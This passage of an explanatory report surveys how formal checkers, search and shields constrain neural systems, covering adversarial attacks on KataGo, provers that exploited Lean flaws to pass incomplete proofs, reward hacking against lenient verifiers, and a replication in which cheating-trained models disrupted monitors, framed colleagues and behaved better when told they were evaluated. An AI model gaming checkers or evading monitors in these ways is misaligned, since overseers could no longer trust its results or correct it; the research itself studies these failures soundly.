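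The maintainers therefore also test their definitions. For example, if a definition of "prime" is right, Lean should be able to prove that 7 is prime and 8 isn't. Such tests and basic facts about the definitions make up 36% of the library. The tests are good at catching errors in edge cases that a reader would overlook, but they can't show that someone chose the wrong concept to define.

It also helps to settle the formal statement before anyone has a proof to defend. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about polynomial maps, the library already contained a formal statement, and a formal proof confirmed the result against it. The Lean version of OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also uses the library's statement, changing only technical matters such as imports and notation.

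Reusing a formal statement avoids the need to trust a new translation, but it also preserves any oddities in the original. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) copies the library's definition of a powerful number, in which every prime factor must occur at least twice. The definition counts 0 and 1 as powerful because neither has any prime factors. This doesn't affect the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are powerful, since 2 is not powerful, but it could affect a different theorem.

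Even with an established library, people have to choose which formal version represents the problem. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), one author selected the best statement when the library offered several. One library entry was the question of how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Because the benchmark requires statements that a system can prove or disprove, *FrontierMath Erdős* replaced this question with three conjectures, one for each value still possible. It also used a model to formalize 17 problems missing from the library.

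Ordinary requirements rarely have a published formal version. Kim and colleagues note that existing methods for comparing translations assume a reference translation, which doesn't exist when a model invents its own predicates. Translating the same text several times and comparing the results requires no reference. In their experiment, GPT-5 added axioms at least once on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in some runs but not in others, so comparing the runs would have exposed the additions. The model also translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about somebody in one run and about everybody in another.

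Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can misread a phrase the same way every time. In one-pass generation, GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs on 94% of FOLIO problems but was right on only 85%, so some of its consistent answers must have been wrong, though not always because of the translation.

Amazon's automated reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy, involve both kinds of translation. The company's staff can review the formal policy once, test it on cases whose outcome they know, and correct it. The chatbot's answers are new each time and too numerous to review this way. If the program mistranslates "refundable within 30 days" as "refundable after 30 days", it can approve a wrong answer even if the formal policy is perfect. The company would have to rely on translating each answer several times,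 or pass the cases where the translations disagree to a person.

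## Whether search and planning correct what a network misjudges

The board game Go avoids the two problems discussed so far. A Go program receives the exact position of every stone, so it can't misread the board, and the rules are short and already formal. The network still has to judge which moves are good and who is winning. Search might correct bad judgements by following moves to their consequences.

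Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers tested it. Its neural network, trained on games KataGo played against itself, takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A symbolic component, Monte Carlo tree search, then explores possible continuations. Each round of the search starts from the current position, follows moves down a tree and adds one new position at the end. If the game is over at that position, the rules determine the result. Otherwise the network estimates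 the chance of winning.

At each of KataGo's own turns in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the estimates and results found so far after move c, π(c) is the network's probability for c, n(c) is the number of positions searched after c, N is the sum of n over the available moves, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest value. KataGo then usually plays the move it has searched most.

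The network therefore affects both which moves the search explores and how it evaluates the positions it reaches. Suppose KataGo must choose between a greedy move and one that defends a group in danger. The network gives the greedy move a probability of 99% and the defensive move 1%, and their average estimates stay at 0.99 and 0.97. If α is 1, the defensive move gets only about 33 of the first 10,000 positions searched. The search will turn to the defensive move if the greedy move's average falls, but this happens only if the search reaches the group's capture, or at least positions where the network's estimate reflects the danger.

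Search makes KataGo much stronger in ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human once it searches more than 128 positions per move.

### A mistake that a little search corrects

Wang and colleagues trained opponents to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponents had no access to KataGo's weights, but they could run its network on any position to predict its replies. They trained first against weaker, earlier versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

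The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secures one corner and leaves stray stones in areas that KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, the opponent passes, and the game ends with the opponent ahead, because the rules KataGo was trained on don't count the territory around the stray stones as KataGo's until it captures them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's final move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%.

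This opponent could no longer exploit KataGo once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. That fits how the search works, since the defeat is only two passes away. When the search tries a pass followed by the opponent's pass, the game ends, and the search uses the exact result instead of the network's estimate.

Wang and colleagues also tried a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only if every remaining legal move was inside territory that the opponent could not take even if KataGo never replied. The first opponent then lost all 1,000 games. In the earlier notation, the rule removed premature passes from S, the set of moves that the system can make, so this failure became impossible. S still contained many other losing moves, and a second opponent, trained against the protected version, induced KataGo to play them.

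The rule also created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever player moves first in a shared area loses stones there. The right choice may be to pass, but the rule forbids it, so KataGo has to sacrifice its stones. In one example, this turns a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5. Another opponent learned to set up such standoffs consistently, although it lost when KataGo played without the rule.

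### A mistake that survives ten million positions

The second opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small group of the opponent's stones. The opponent gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. The opponent trained against versions of KataGo that searched up to 131,072 positions per move, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

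| Positions KataGo searched per move | Passing rule | Opponent's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | no | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | no | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | no | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points. But even at the lowest plausible values, the opponent wins more than half its games against a search that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

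The opponent is otherwise a poor player. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server. An expert on the team learned the ring strategy from its games and, without a computer's help, used the strategy to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games.

The fault lies in how the network evaluates rings. Wang and colleagues changed a stone or two in some positions so that the ring was no longer complete, without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo's network then gave a very different estimate of who was winning. During games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

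Averaging many estimates does little to fix this error, because most positions that the search reaches from a position with a ring still contain the ring, and the network makes the same error in nearly all of them. Averaging helps more when some estimates are too high and others too low, since the errors then partly cancel. To correct the network's error here, the search has to reach positions after the capture.

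The opponent's training made its captures harder for KataGo's search to foresee. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that an earlier version of the opponent won against KataGo with little search and 25 that the final version won against KataGo searching 10 million positions. On average, KataGo's last chance to save the game came 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 moves before it in the second. If there are ten plausible moves at each turn, two extra moves multiply the number of possible sequences by 100.

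More search helps. In ten decisive positions where KataGo had gone wrong after searching 1,600 positions, it found a winning move in eight after searching 500,000. This is better evidence than the opponent's falling win rates, which might have fallen partly because the opponent predicts KataGo's moves less well when KataGo searches more. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion. With unlimited search it would never make a mistake, because every line would reach the end of the game, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, which is too many to search.

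### Retraining the network

Since more search was impractical, the next option was to improve the network's judgement. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to do this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

The first was KataGo's official training, which since December 2022 had started a small share of games from ring positions. The second had nine rounds. In each, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent until its results stopped improving, then trained the opponent to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this network learns a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

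All three lost to newly trained opponents.

| Defended program | Opponent's method | Positions searched per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final opponent | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate opponent | ring | 512 | 81% |
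| KataGo after nine rounds, separate opponent | ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The retrained programs had learned to beat the opponents they trained against, and the December 2023 network never lost to the original ring opponent. But the new opponents used rings of other sizes or put different shapes inside them. Humans find these variations no harder, so the networks had apparently learned particular examples rather than the general idea of a ring.

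In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a situation where it would then need to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo still makes this mistake although its search applies that rule exactly and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design alone is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent shares its weaknesses may never encounter a position that exposes them. The ring attack also beats other leading Go programs, so different systems may not fail independently.

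Retraining and search together made KataGo harder to beat. The separate opponent in the table won 81% of games when the retrained program searched 512 positions, but 4% when it searched 4,096. The original KataGo lost almost every game at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, though finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

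These experiments are now fairly old. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack in its survey of attacks on game-playing agents. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how a 2026 version of KataGo would do.

### A planner that reaches the goal

Search can do much better on a problem small enough to solve completely. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm on the Towers of Hanoi. The arm has to move a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right one, using a middle platform as temporary space. It can move only one block at a time and must never put a larger block on a smaller one.

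In their hybrid, a neural detector locates the blocks in camera images, a classical planner called MetricFF works out the moves, and neural controllers carry them out. The hybrid learned its planning rules and controllers from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, with some labels from people, and its training included no demonstrations of the puzzle being solved. They compared it with π0, a neural model that turns images and a command directly into arm movements. They trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. One version of π0 received only the command to play the game, while another received a correct plan, one step at a time.

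The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. The table gives the measured success rates and, in brackets, the rates expected if each move succeeded independently at the single-move rate.

| System | Single move | Three blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 99% | 95% (93%) | 78% (86%) |
| π0 with one command | 87% | 34% (38%) | 0% (12%) |
| π0 with a correct plan | 60% | 0% (3%) | 0% (0%) |

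On three blocks, the hybrid's lead is about what we would expect from the single-move rates, so it is better evidence for the hybrid's controllers than for its planner. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute π0's failures on this task mainly to errors in carrying out moves. The last row supports this, since a correct plan did not help a network that could not follow it reliably.

The four-block puzzle is a better test of planning, because none of the systems had seen it in training. Both versions of π0 tended to repeat the movements for three blocks, while the hybrid's planner used the same rules to find a new sequence. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus takes the study as support for hybrids, particularly for their ability to generalise, but notes that this hybrid is purpose-built and that the approach is "not a panacea".

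Three blocks have only 27 legal arrangements and four have 81, so a planner could examine them all. The rules determine what each move leads to, and the planner returns a plan only if that plan reaches the goal. MetricFF uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide what to try first, but a bad estimate only slows the search and may lengthen the plan. It can't make an invalid plan valid, just as a useless construction can't make AlphaGeometry prove a false theorem. KataGo's search usually has to stop before the end of the game and rely on the network's estimate of the rest. KataGo also has to play a move, whereas a planner that runs out of time can report that it has found no plan.

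Duggan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to plan from pictures of the start and the goal. Of its 50 plans, 42 were optimal and 8 were invalid. Newer models may do better, and a hard critic like those in LLM-Modulo would reject the invalid plans.

### Where the network's errors remain

A complete search can still produce a wrong plan if its rules are wrong. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) describes how the Tufts University team behind the robot study learned its planner's rules. The learned rule for the Towers of Hanoi allows a move only if nothing is on top of the block or its destination, and the destination is larger than the block. If the method had missed the size condition, the planner would have returned a five-move solution to the three-block puzzle that puts the middle block on the smallest, because it is shorter than the correct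 seven-move solution.

Errors of this kind are common when language models write the rules. *LOOP* (2025) reports that LLM+P, which has a language model write the planning problem for a classical planner, succeeded on 55% of tasks, compared with at most 19% for a language model without a symbolic planner. The planner helped a great deal, but LLM+P still failed in complex domains because of basic errors in the files it gave the planner. LOOP, which refines its solutions step by step, reached 86%.

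*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write the rules for a robot's task from a single demonstration, then corrects them in several stages, partly using feedback from execution. The system succeeded 93.3% of the time on average, compared with 78.3% for a planner based on a vision-language model alone.

The planner also needs to know where everything is at the start. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) and *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) both use pretrained models to read these facts from images, then search for a plan under explicit rules. Both report much better results than letting such models choose actions directly. If the model wrongly reports that a cup is in the cupboard, the robot may discover the error when it opens the door and recover from it, provided the system checks what it finds and plans again.

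*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* uses Monte Carlo tree search, as KataGo does, so the choice of search algorithm doesn't determine whether a system depends on learned estimates. A large task can make a system depend on them. For example, a warehouse planner might have time to search only ten steps ahead and use a network to estimate how well the rest of the day will go. Each of the ten steps would obey the rules, but the choice between plans would again depend on the network's estimates.

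## Whether a checker holds up when a model is trained against it

A prover's guarantee depends on its checker being correct, just as a planner's depends on its rules being correct. Mistakes in a checker matter more when developers use its results to train the network, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof, because the network can then learn to produce invalid proofs that the checker accepts.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe a common way to do this. A model writes several proofs of the same statement. Each proof earns a reward r of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, and the training program calculates

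advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

It then adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If Lean accepts one attempt out of eight, that attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven each have about −0.4.

This calculation uses only the verdict, so an attempt that passes because of a flaw in Lean gets the same 2.6 as a real proof. Kim and Yun also reward individual steps, counting everything after the first error as failed. This raised one prover's score on a standard benchmark from 56.7% to 59.2%. But the extra feedback also comes from Lean, so it doesn't protect against flaws in Lean.

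### Rare errors and rarer proofs

The earlier formula gives the share of accepted proofs that are false. If a checker wrongly accepts 1 attempt in 10,000 and 1 attempt in 1,000 is a true proof, that share is about 9%. On harder problems, where only 1 attempt in 100,000 is a true proof, the share is about 91%. A million attempts then include 10 true proofs and 100 false ones that pass.

Training makes this worse by making accepted attempts more common. As a simplified example, suppose each round doubles the weight of accepted attempts relative to rejected ones. On the harder problems, false proofs that pass start as 0.01% of the model's attempts. After 20 rounds, they make up about 90%, and true proofs make up 9%. On the easier problems, these two final shares are roughly reversed.

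What a model learns on one problem also affects how it handles others. A proof of one theorem may help little with the next, but a trick that exploits the checker could work on many theorems, so training on a large collection would probably favour the trick even more. But a model can't learn a trick it never tries, and millions of attempts may miss a flaw that takes an unusual construction to exploit.

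### A flaw that one prover exploited

Lean lets people leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and normally warns them that the proof is incomplete. Some versions failed to give this warning under certain conditions. In 2025, the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper reported that the smaller model, with 7 billion weights, had exploited this flaw, so that incomplete proofs counted as finished.

In a discussion on the Lean community's chat, Jason Rute said that the flaw also got past the editor's display, a normal build and lean4checker, a tool that runs finished proofs through the kernel again. He was replying to a participant who thought that normal compilation would have caught the problem. Lean4checker found no error because the theorem had never reached the kernel's records. The software around the kernel had reported success even though the kernel never accepted the theorem.

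Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this still happens. They tested three provers on four benchmarks without training them further. Each prover either wrote complete proofs on its own or worked within a tree search that used Lean's verdicts to choose which proof plan to extend. They then had Lean list the axioms that each compiled proof depended on. A gap in a proof appears in this list as an extra axiom, even if Lean gave no warning.

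The table gives the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved according to the compiler | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

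With four times as many independent attempts, the compiler accepted solutions to five more problems, but only one of the five was a real gain. Tree search produced more real solutions and more invalid ones. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the invalid proofs to the search. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences between the shares of solutions removed as invalid mean little.

The audit found no such proofs from the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, although their developers also used Lean's verdicts in training. So training against a flawed checker does not always teach a model to exploit the flaw. DeepSeek's prover also did not exploit the flaw on the other three benchmarks, which cover easier competition problems and physics. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model lacked the knowledge of formalized physics to write the code the trick requires.

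### Checkers that reward too little

Training against a sound checker can also teach a model the wrong thing. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier checks whether the program meets its specification, but not whether the specification is useful. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, it would accept a specification that requires only a result at least as large as every number in the list. That specification would also allow the answer 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. An empty specification passes for every program because it requires nothing.

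Huang and colleagues therefore added a test to the reward. They ran each program on inputs proposed by a language model, then replaced the correct outputs with wrong ones. An accurate specification should reject these incorrect input-output pairs. A model earns 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if it passes verification, and up to 0.50 more depending on the share of incorrect pairs the specification rejects.

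Under these rules alone, an empty specification would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. A model could easily learn to prefer the empty specification. Huang and colleagues therefore gave no reward for empty specifications, or for answers that changed the program or assumed what they were supposed to prove.

They also trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, using either the full reward or the reward with one part removed. Before this training, the model rejected 18% of the wrong pairs. It rejected 22% after training with the full reward and 19% after training without the test on wrong pairs. Without the reward for verification, it rejected 29%, but fewer of its specifications passed verification than before the training. With either check alone, the model could still be rewarded for specifications that the other check would have penalised.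 Even for the best model they trained, only 10% of first attempts passed verification, and it rejected 24% of the wrong pairs, so removing one kind of gaming was far from enough to produce good specifications.

The damage a lenient checker does is usually hard to measure, because nobody knows the true score. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task for which they could calculate it. A language model with 4 billion weights had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action, citing whichever of ten features were responsible. There were only 124,416 possible cases, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered in each. The researchers trained copies of the model with different checkers and recorded the true score throughout, starting from 0.731.

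| Checker that supplied the reward | Score from that checker after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Rewards citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Rewards the correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the second checker, the model learned to cite almost every feature. In two runs, it ended up citing an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features, although three were enough in an example that Arunkumar and colleagues examined. Judged by the reward alone, the explanations would have seemed to be improving. The last checker instead gave almost every attempt full marks, so in 137 of 150 training steps the model had no difference in scores to learn from.

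The model still improved with two inaccurate checkers, one that confused some related features and one that used a language model as judge, because both mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. The second checker preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time, a rate Arunkumar and colleagues could measure before any training. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the true score with this checker was always lower than with the exact checker, and clearly lower in seven, but the size of the loss varied a lot. The task is also quite unlike theorem proving, but these results suggest that a flaw a model can exploit in the same way every time does more damage than equally frequent random errors.

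### Bugs outside the proofs

The trusted base of a verified program includes more than the kernel, as a 2026 test of lean-zip illustrates. Ten AI agents wrote this file compression program in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the verified program. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code wouldn't assume it was free of bugs. The agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, ran the program on malformed files 105.8 million times and found no memory fault in the verified code.

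It did find two bugs elsewhere. Lean's runtime, the ordinary C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run, could reserve too little memory for an extremely large request. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. That code used the size stated in a file without checking it, and could crash as a result.

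The compression theorem remains true despite both bugs, because it describes a mathematical function and the bugs affect a program running on a computer. The result is still impressive, since compression software written in C has a long history of memory faults. But an attacker needs only one exploitable bug, and a model rewarded for crashing the program would have learned to target the archive reader or the runtime.

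The security company Trail of Bits found a flaw that did let people prove false statements. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that one low-level text function gave different results in Lean's logic and in compiled code. Lean can use the results of compiled code in a proof, so this disagreement produced a contradiction, and from a contradiction one can prove anything. Trail of Bits used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. (Anthropic's genuine formalization takes 13 million.)

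The kernel was not at fault here either. A proof that relies on compiled code has to assume the compiler is right, and Lean lists this assumption as an extra axiom. The assumption would have appeared in the list of axioms behind the short proof, but the editor showed only the usual marks of a correct proof.

### False proofs that the kernel accepted

In July 2026, people found flaws in Lean's kernel itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, helped by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the first. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already interfere in simpler ways. The flaw did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

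The second flaw was more serious. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, even when people checked the proof with Comparator. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, forum user skybrian quotes the Lean team's account, which says that Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" contained no gaps, and the kernel accepted it because of a missing check.

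The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the same flaw, but that version had a different one, and the proof exploited both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of nanoda's flaw.

AlphaProof guaranteed that even a misaligned network could not get a false theorem past the kernel, but only if the kernel was sound. These flaws show that it can be unsound. However, the July 28 flaw could be reached only through metaprogramming, in which a user's code constructs statements and sends them directly to the kernel. Lean's normal front end would have caught the error. A developer who lets a model submit only ordinary proof steps therefore exposes much less of the kernel than one who lets it write arbitrary Lean programs.

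### What the defences would have caught

People who trust formal checking can reply that these flaws were found and that Lean's developers fixed them. They can also point to two precautions. The first is to allow only standard axioms, as Comparator does. Its sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits three. The second is to check each proof with several independently written kernels. In a June 2026 presentation, the Lean project lists four and argues that disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone.

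| Flaw | List of axioms | Another checker |
|---|---|---|
| Missing warning about gaps | Catches it | lean4checker missed it |
| Compiled code disagrees with the logic | Catches it | Catches it only if it refuses the extra axiom |
| Kernel flaw of July 28 | Misses it | Current nanoda catches it, but lean4lean shares the flaw |
| Bugs in Lean's runtime and lean-zip's archive reader | Misses them | Misses them |
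| Empty specifications | Misses them | Misses them |

Lean4lean, another of the listed kernels, shares the July 28 flaw because its developers copied that part of the official kernel's design. The Lean Language Reference describes another kernel flaw. Nanoda also accepted the false proof in that case, but the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it.

The value of a second kernel depends on how often the two make the same mistake. In the harder problems above, a million attempts include 10 true proofs and 100 false ones that the first kernel accepts. If the second kernel has the same error rate and its errors are independent, it will accept about one in 10,000 of those false proofs, and only 0.1% of the proofs that pass both kernels will be false. If it accepts one in ten, because the designs overlap or the model has learned to combine flaws, half of the proofs that pass both will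 be false.

Lean's developers fix flaws quickly. They submitted a fix for the July 28 flaw an hour after someone reported it, and released it after a review. They merged part of the fix for the Trail of Bits flaw within about three hours and the rest five days later. But those times run from the report, and a model in training could exploit a flaw for weeks before anyone noticed. Its weights would still favour the trick after the fix. Fixes also help only those who upgrade. Vamshi and Yang ran their tests on Lean 4.15.0, where the trick that DeepSeek's developers had described for version 4.9.0 still worked.

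An axiom audit that runs after training, like the one Vamshi and Yang performed, corrects the published score but not the model. If developers run the audit before they assign the reward, incomplete proofs get no reward and training makes them less common. This takes little effort, because Lean can list a proof's axioms automatically. The audit doesn't catch a flaw in the kernel or a specification that leaves out what people want.

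### Whether gaming a checker spreads

If training has made a model reliably search for loopholes, the model is already misaligned in that kind of task. More worryingly, it may also become misaligned in tasks unrelated to the checker, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that this had happened.

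Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the design of that study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic's researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through training on invented documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Anthropic found three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting is meant to give the model less reason to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general.

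Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four models whose weights are public, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The models had to write programs that passed a set of tests, and they could cheat in three ways to pass without a correct program.

In the version with prompts, the instructions described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat in most training settings. In the version with documents, Golechha and colleagues first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and research papers. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

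The table gives three of the most misaligned runs with prompts and all four runs in which models learned to cheat after reading the documents. The average covers all the misalignment tests. In the two tests shown separately, a model could disrupt a system that monitored it or frame a colleague.

| Model and version | Average | Disrupted the monitor | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
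| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The evidence that cheating caused the alarming 65% rate of framing a colleague is weaker than it looks. When Golechha and colleagues trained models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled, the small Olmo model still became somewhat more misaligned. For the larger Olmo model and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents alone raised average misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen with its own model. Some of the bad behaviour may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents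 with the prompts, three models became more misaligned and GPT-OSS 120B became less so.

The remedies need more testing too. In a trial on the small Olmo model, rates of disrupting the monitor and framing a colleague were highest with inoculation prompts, although the results were unclear. The tests may also understate the problem, because one model that had learned to cheat behaved better when its instructions mentioned that it was being evaluated.

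The replication therefore suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can make it behave worse in other tasks, but this doesn't happen reliably, and nobody can yet predict which models it will affect. Both experiments used ordinary program tests, which are much easier to fool than Lean, so they provide little direct evidence about provers. A model that only writes proofs also has few opportunities for misconduct such as framing a colleague. The risk is greater for a general-purpose model that is trained partly against a proof checker and then works as an agent. Closing loopholes in the checker would give such a model less practice at cheating, as well as keeping out false proofs.

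## Whether symbolic limits on actions prevent misaligned behaviour

A symbolic component that limits actions needs a description of what each action does and up-to-date information about the situation, because the effects of an action depend on the world. For example, the command "open valve 3" could satisfy every written rule and still flood a basement if a plumber had disconnected the pipe that morning. Checking a proof requires no information about the world, because its correctness depends only on the formal system it belongs to. Even if the component has both the description and the information, a network with unintended aims can still choose which of the permitted actions to take.

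### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to systems that learn by trial and error. In its running example, a program controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and is trained to use as little energy as possible. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, while between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

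The construction has five steps.

1. People write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A program converts the rules into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks whether the rules still hold.
2. People model the environment in the same form. The model can be coarse, and for the tank it leaves out energy use entirely, but it must allow for everything that could really happen to the water level.
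3. A program combines the two into a game. In each turn, the environment produces any observation that the model allows, and the controller then picks an action. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. The program finds the set W of states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.
5. During operation, the shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in W.

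The standard way to find W is to start with the set F of safe states and repeatedly remove those from which the environment can force a violation:

W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g in Wᵢ : for every observation l, some action a has δ(g, l, a) in Wᵢ}

Here δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows g after observation l and action a. The program stops when a round removes nothing. (This F contains safe states, unlike the F that stood for failures in earlier sections.)

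Once opened, the tank's valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so when the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. A filter that checked only whether the tank was already overflowing would act too late.

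A shield can give the network a list of permitted actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any forbidden action with a permitted one. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024) classify both designs as neurosymbolic in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*. In the second design, the shield has to stay on after training because the network may still propose forbidden actions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that penalising the network for these proposals does not guarantee that it stops making them, so a controller with a perfect safety record behind a shield may be dangerous without one.

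### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system never breaks its safety rules in any environment that fits the model. The proof doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it covers a malicious controller as well as an error-prone one. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation.

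The guarantee no longer holds when the environment doesn't fit the model. Suppose a worn valve lets in 5 litres per second instead of 2. The shield still allows the controller to open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank can overflow within three seconds. The shield's construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to work in environments that fit the model, so after a departure the shield has no basis for blocking any action.

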